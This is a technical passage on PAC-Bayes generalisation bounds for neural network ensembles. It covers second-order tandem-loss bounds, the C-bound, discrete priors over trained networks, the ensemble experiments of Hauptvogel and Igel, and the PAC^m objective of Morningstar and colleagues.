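The first row compares one chain with the other two, so 94.0% is a practical ceiling, 8.5 points above the single network's 85.5%. The mean-field Gaussian, which covers only one mode, gains 3.3 of those points, more than a third, and the deep ensemble gains 6.0. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of modes, because a diagonal Gaussian also has the wrong shape within its mode.

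A closer match to the posterior did not always improve predictions. On artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was 70.9% accurate, compared with 77.0% for the deep ensemble and 71.0% for a single network.

Hauptvogel and Igel go further and argue that an ensemble should not try to approximate the posterior. In a regular model, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem implies that the posterior concentrates on one best parameter as the data grow. Networks sampled from it then become alike, and their errors no longer cancel. The theorem assumes that different weights compute different functions, which is false for neural networks, so the argument applies to them only loosely.

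Their experiments are better evidence. Equal-weight ensembles matched the published results of Bayesian methods on four datasets, and beat one of those methods by 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-100. But these Bayesian methods were approximations that used little compute. The deep ensemble did 1.1 points worse on uncorrupted CIFAR-10 images than the reference of Izmailov and colleagues, which used far more compute.

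### Giving an ensemble a finite complexity term

A deep ensemble cannot serve directly as $Q$ in a bound with a Gaussian prior. It puts all its probability on a finite set of weight vectors, and a continuous prior gives any such set zero probability. The ratio $q/p$ is then infinite, and so is $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, however many members the ensemble has.

One remedy is to add noise around each member, which turns the ensemble into a mixture of Gaussians. A MultiSWAG mixture already has this form. The noise has to be wide enough to keep the complexity term down, because every tenfold reduction in its standard deviation adds about 2.3 nats per weight, or more than a million nats for a network with 471,000 weights. Because of the $\log K$ limit, an ensemble of ordinary size then has almost the same complexity term as a single Gaussian.

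The alternative is a discrete prior. List $M$ networks in advance, give each a prior probability of $1/M$, and let $Q$ assign them weights $\rho_1,\dots,\rho_M$. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\log M+\sum_{i=1}^M\rho_i\log\rho_i ,$$

which is zero for equal weights and never exceeds $\log M$, or 4.8 nats for 120 networks. The price is that, if training produced the networks, the bound has to use other examples. A prior over compressed files avoids this restriction, but then every network needs a short file.

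### Equal errors, different mistakes

A finite complexity term makes the bound valid, but the bound still does not reflect the benefit of averaging. In a made-up two-class problem, three networks are each wrong on 10% of inputs, and each always gives probability 0.9 to the label it chooses. Their errors may fall on the same inputs, occur independently, or fall on three separate sets of inputs.

| Mistakes | Error of a single draw | Cross-entropy of a single draw | Error of the average | Cross-entropy of the average |
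|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the same inputs | 10% | 0.325 | 10% | 0.325 |
| Independent | 10% | 0.325 | 2.8% | 0.217 |
| On separate inputs | 10% | 0.325 | 0% | 0.211 |

If the mistakes fall on separate inputs, at most one network is wrong on any input. The correct label then gets an average probability of at least $(0.9+0.9+0.1)/3\approx0.63$, so the averaged prediction is always right. A single randomly drawn network is still wrong 10% of the time, so at the same complexity term an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound gives all three ensembles the same certificate.

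The errors of real networks are far from independent. If 25 classifiers each had an error rate of 8.2% and made independent mistakes, their majority vote would have an error rate below 0.01%, according to a formula in Hauptvogel and Igel's appendix. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, combining 24 ResNet20s reduced the error only from 8.2% to 6.2%.

### From single errors to shared errors

The factor-of-two bound on a majority vote comes from Markov's inequality. Let $z$ be the share of $Q$'s probability on networks that misclassify a given example. The vote can fail only if $z\ge\frac12$, which happens with probability at most $2\,\mathbb E[z]=2L(Q)$. This bound does not take into account whether the networks err on the same examples.

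Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues (2020), in *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote*, apply the same inequality to $z^2$:

$$L(\text{vote})\le\Pr\!\big(z^2\ge\tfrac14\big)\le4\,\mathbb E[z^2]=4T .$$

$T$ is the tandem loss, the probability that two networks drawn independently from $Q$ are both wrong on the same example. It is easy to measure by counting the mistakes that each pair of networks shares.

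To replace the true tandem loss by the measured one, $\hat T$, they treat each pair as a single hypothesis. A pair drawn from $Q$ has twice the KL divergence from a pair drawn from $P$, so the λ bound becomes

$$L(\text{vote})\le4\left(\frac{\hat T}{1-\frac\lambda2}+\frac{2\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log\frac{2\sqrt n}\delta}{n\lambda\left(1-\frac\lambda2\right)}\right).$$

The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) presents the bound in the same form and notes that the kl version is tighter but harder to minimise.

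With two classes, the tandem loss has a second form that shows the role of diversity:

$$T=L(Q)-\tfrac12D,$$

where $D$ is the probability that two random draws from $Q$ predict different labels. The bound on the vote is then $4L(Q)-2D$, which is below the factor-of-two bound whenever $D$ exceeds $L(Q)$. Measuring $D$ requires no labels, so one can use unlabelled data. Masegosa and colleagues warn that estimates of $D$ converge slowly, and that this route helps only if there are many more unlabelled examples than labelled ones.

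An older alternative, the C-bound, also uses the tandem loss. For $L(Q)<\frac12$,

$$L(\text{vote})\le\frac{T-L(Q)^2}{T-L(Q)+\frac14}.$$

If the true values of $T$ and $L(Q)$ were known, the C-bound would never be looser than $4T$. As the number of independent classifiers with the same error below 50% grows, the C-bound tends to zero, while $4T$ tends to $4L(Q)^2$. However, the C-bound's denominator is hard to estimate from data and makes the bound hard to minimise. In earlier work on random forests, Lorenzen and colleagues found that the factor-of-two bound was usually tighter than the C-bound in practice.

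For the three made-up ensembles, the bounds with known error rates are:

| Mistakes | Error of the vote | $2L(Q)$ | $4T$ | C-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the same inputs | 10% | 20% | 40% | 36% |
| Independent | 2.8% | 20% | 16% | 15.8% |
| On separate inputs | 0% | 20% | 13.3% | 12.7% |

Both second-order bounds rank the ensembles correctly but remain far above the true error. They improve as the ensembles grow. With 100 networks, each wrong on a different 1% of inputs, $2L(Q)$ is 2% and $4T$ is 0.04%.

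These figures leave out the complexity term, which matters more here than in an ordinary bound because the second-order bound doubles the KL and then multiplies everything by four. The 600-unit network of Dziugaite and Roy has a KL of 5,144 nats, 55,000 training images and a training error of 2.8%. Its tandem loss on those images can't be below the square of that error, 0.08%. Even at that minimum, the kl form only bounds the true tandem loss at about 17.5%, and the vote's error at 70%. Doubling the published certificate of 16.1% bounds the vote's error at 32.2%. For a Gaussian with a KL of thousands of nats, or a mixture of a few such Gaussians, a second-order bound therefore makes the certificate worse, however diverse the draws are.

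### Guarantees for real ensembles

Hauptvogel and Igel avoid the large complexity term by using a discrete prior over trained networks. They trained the networks on the full training set, used half of the test set to choose the weights $\rho$ and compute the bound, and measured accuracy on the other half. They swapped the halves and averaged the results. Except for IMDB, where the snapshots came from a separate experiment, the bounds in the table cover the main ensembles together with snapshots saved during training. The table lists the error bounds as guaranteed accuracies, which hold with 95% probability.

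| Network and dataset | Guarantee, equal weights | Guarantee, optimised weights | Test accuracy of the optimised vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 42.5% | 74.3% | 93.8% |
| ResNet110, CIFAR-10 | 55.9% | 79.2% | 95.5% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 79.4% | 83.3% | 96.6% |
| ResNet110, CIFAR-100 | 0% | 12.7% | 79.1% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 17.2% | 27.7% | 82.9% |
| ResNet50, retina images | 68.6% | 69.5% | 91.2% |
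| CNN-LSTM, film reviews (IMDB) | 57.6% | 59.4% | 87.4% |

The largest improvements from optimising the ensemble weights probably come from discarding poor snapshots. In a separate experiment that used only the final, fully trained network from each run, the guarantee for ResNet20 was 71.8% with either equal or optimised weights.

The guarantees are loose even though the complexity term, with 120 networks and 5,000 images, adds less than 0.002 per example before doubling. Most of the looseness comes from the factor of four and the many mistakes the networks share. For ResNet20, the guarantee implies that two random members are both wrong on roughly 4 to 5% of images, while a single network is wrong on about 8%. Two networks must share less than half of their mistakes for $4T$ to be smaller than $2L(Q)$, and these seem to share slightly more than half.

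A standard test-set bound would be simpler and give a much better guarantee. It applies because the final networks and their equal weights do not depend on the test images, so their average is one fixed predictor. Its 6.2% error on 5,000 images would guarantee an accuracy of about 92.9%. Even for the best single network, whose measured accuracy was 91.8%, the kl bound with the same prior over 120 networks would guarantee about 89.7%, which is more than the second-order bound guarantees.

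The second-order bound is more useful for choosing the weights. When Hauptvogel and Igel minimised a bound on single draws, nearly all the weight went to one network, which removes the benefit of the ensemble. Minimising the second-order bound, which uses the tandem loss, kept the weight spread over many training runs and made it safe to include the snapshots. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-100, adding the snapshots with equal weights reduced the accuracy from 79.4% to 78.0%, while optimised weights kept it at 79.3%. But optimising the weights requires labelled images that the equal-weight ensemble does not need, and on the CIFAR datasets it brought no clear gain over weighting the final networks equally.

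### PAC^m and the loss of the average

A bound can also target the cross-entropy of the averaged prediction instead of the error of a vote. Morningstar, Alemi and Dillon (2022), in *PAC^m-Bayes*, draw $m$ networks from $Q$, average the probabilities that they give to the correct label, and only then take the logarithm:

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E_{w_1,\dots,w_m\sim Q}\left[\log\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m p(y_i\mid x_i,w_j)\right]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}{\beta n}.$$

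The parameter $\beta$ sets the weight on fitting the data relative to staying near the prior. With $m=1$ and $\beta=1$, the objective is the standard one for variational inference, the negative ELBO divided by $n$. For a fixed $Q$, the objective never increases as $m$ grows, and it approaches the training loss of the full model average plus the KL term. Changing the standard objective to this one takes one line of code.

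A small example shows why the order of averaging and taking the logarithm matters. Suppose that half of the observations are −2 and half are 2, and that each network predicts a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 around a single value. Leaving out constants, a network that always predicts 0 has a loss of 2. A $Q$ that chooses equally between networks predicting −2 and 2 has an average single-draw loss of 4, because each network is off by 4 on half of the observations. Minimizing the standard objective therefore favors predicting 0, even though no observation is near 0. But the loss of the averaged prediction is only $\log2\approx0.69$ for the second $Q$. If we average $m=2$ randomly drawn networks, the expected loss is 2.35, which is still higher than the loss from predicting 0. With $m=3$, it falls to 1.56.

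Morningstar and colleagues ran a similar experiment with real networks. In their 10,000 data points, the output followed one of two branches, but each network could predict only one value per input, with fixed noise around it. They trained $Q$ as a single Gaussian and as a mixture of two. The table gives the KL divergence between the true distribution of the outputs and the model average. The middle row shows results for an earlier objective by Masegosa, which rewards diversity by subtracting a variance term from the standard objective.

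| Training objective | One Gaussian | Two Gaussians |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (ELBO) | 14.21 | 14.19 |
| With a variance term | 11.57 | 9.09 |
| PAC^m | 0.15 | 0.63 |

Adding a second component to $Q$ barely changed the result under the standard objective. This is expected from the $\log K$ limit, by which a second component can improve the objective by at most $\log2/10{,}000\approx0.00007$. Both components ended up on networks that predict the middle.

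With PAC^m, a single Gaussian over the weights was enough to produce both branches. Different draws from that Gaussian computed different functions, so functional diversity does not require several modes in weight space. Adding a second component did not improve the result.

Much of PAC^m's advantage depends on restricting each network to one predicted value per input. When Morningstar and colleagues let each network predict two values, the standard objective reached a divergence of 0.017 and PAC^m reached 0.007. In image classification, all the objectives gave similar accuracy, but PAC^m had a lower KL divergence from the prior.

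PAC^m has a PAC-Bayes theorem behind it, but it does not yield a useful risk certificate. The theorem adds a slack term to the objective. Under an assumption about how strongly the loss varies between examples, measured by $s$, the slack is at most

$$\frac{s^2\beta m}{2}+\left(1+\frac1{\beta m}\right)\log m .$$

This limit does not shrink as the dataset grows. For $m=10$ and $s=1$, it is about 4.4 nats even at the best $\beta$, while guessing uniformly among ten classes has a cross-entropy of 2.3 nats. The theorem also requires a finite KL divergence, so it gives no guarantee for an ensemble of fixed points under a continuous prior.

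### Diversity as a training objective

Rewarding diversity directly in training helps only if the individual networks stay accurate. In the two-class formula $T=L(Q)-\frac12D$, one extra point of average error cancels the gain from two extra points of disagreement. Bagging, a common way to increase diversity, trains each network on a different random resample of the data. In Hauptvogel and Igel's experiments, it made every ensemble worse. For ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 92.9%.

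Joint training with a diversity term has also had mixed results. Hauptvogel and Igel describe 2022 work by Ortega, Cabañas and Masegosa, who trained all the ensemble members together on an objective derived from a PAC-Bayes bound. For larger networks such as ResNet20, this did not make the ensembles much more diverse, and they performed about as well as, or worse than, ensembles whose members were trained separately.

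Hauptvogel and Igel add that joint training invalidates the guarantee, because the networks then depend on the data used to compute the bound. This objection applies to a discrete prior over the trained networks. With noise around each member and a prior fixed in advance, the guarantee would still hold, but the complexity term would again be thousands of nats.
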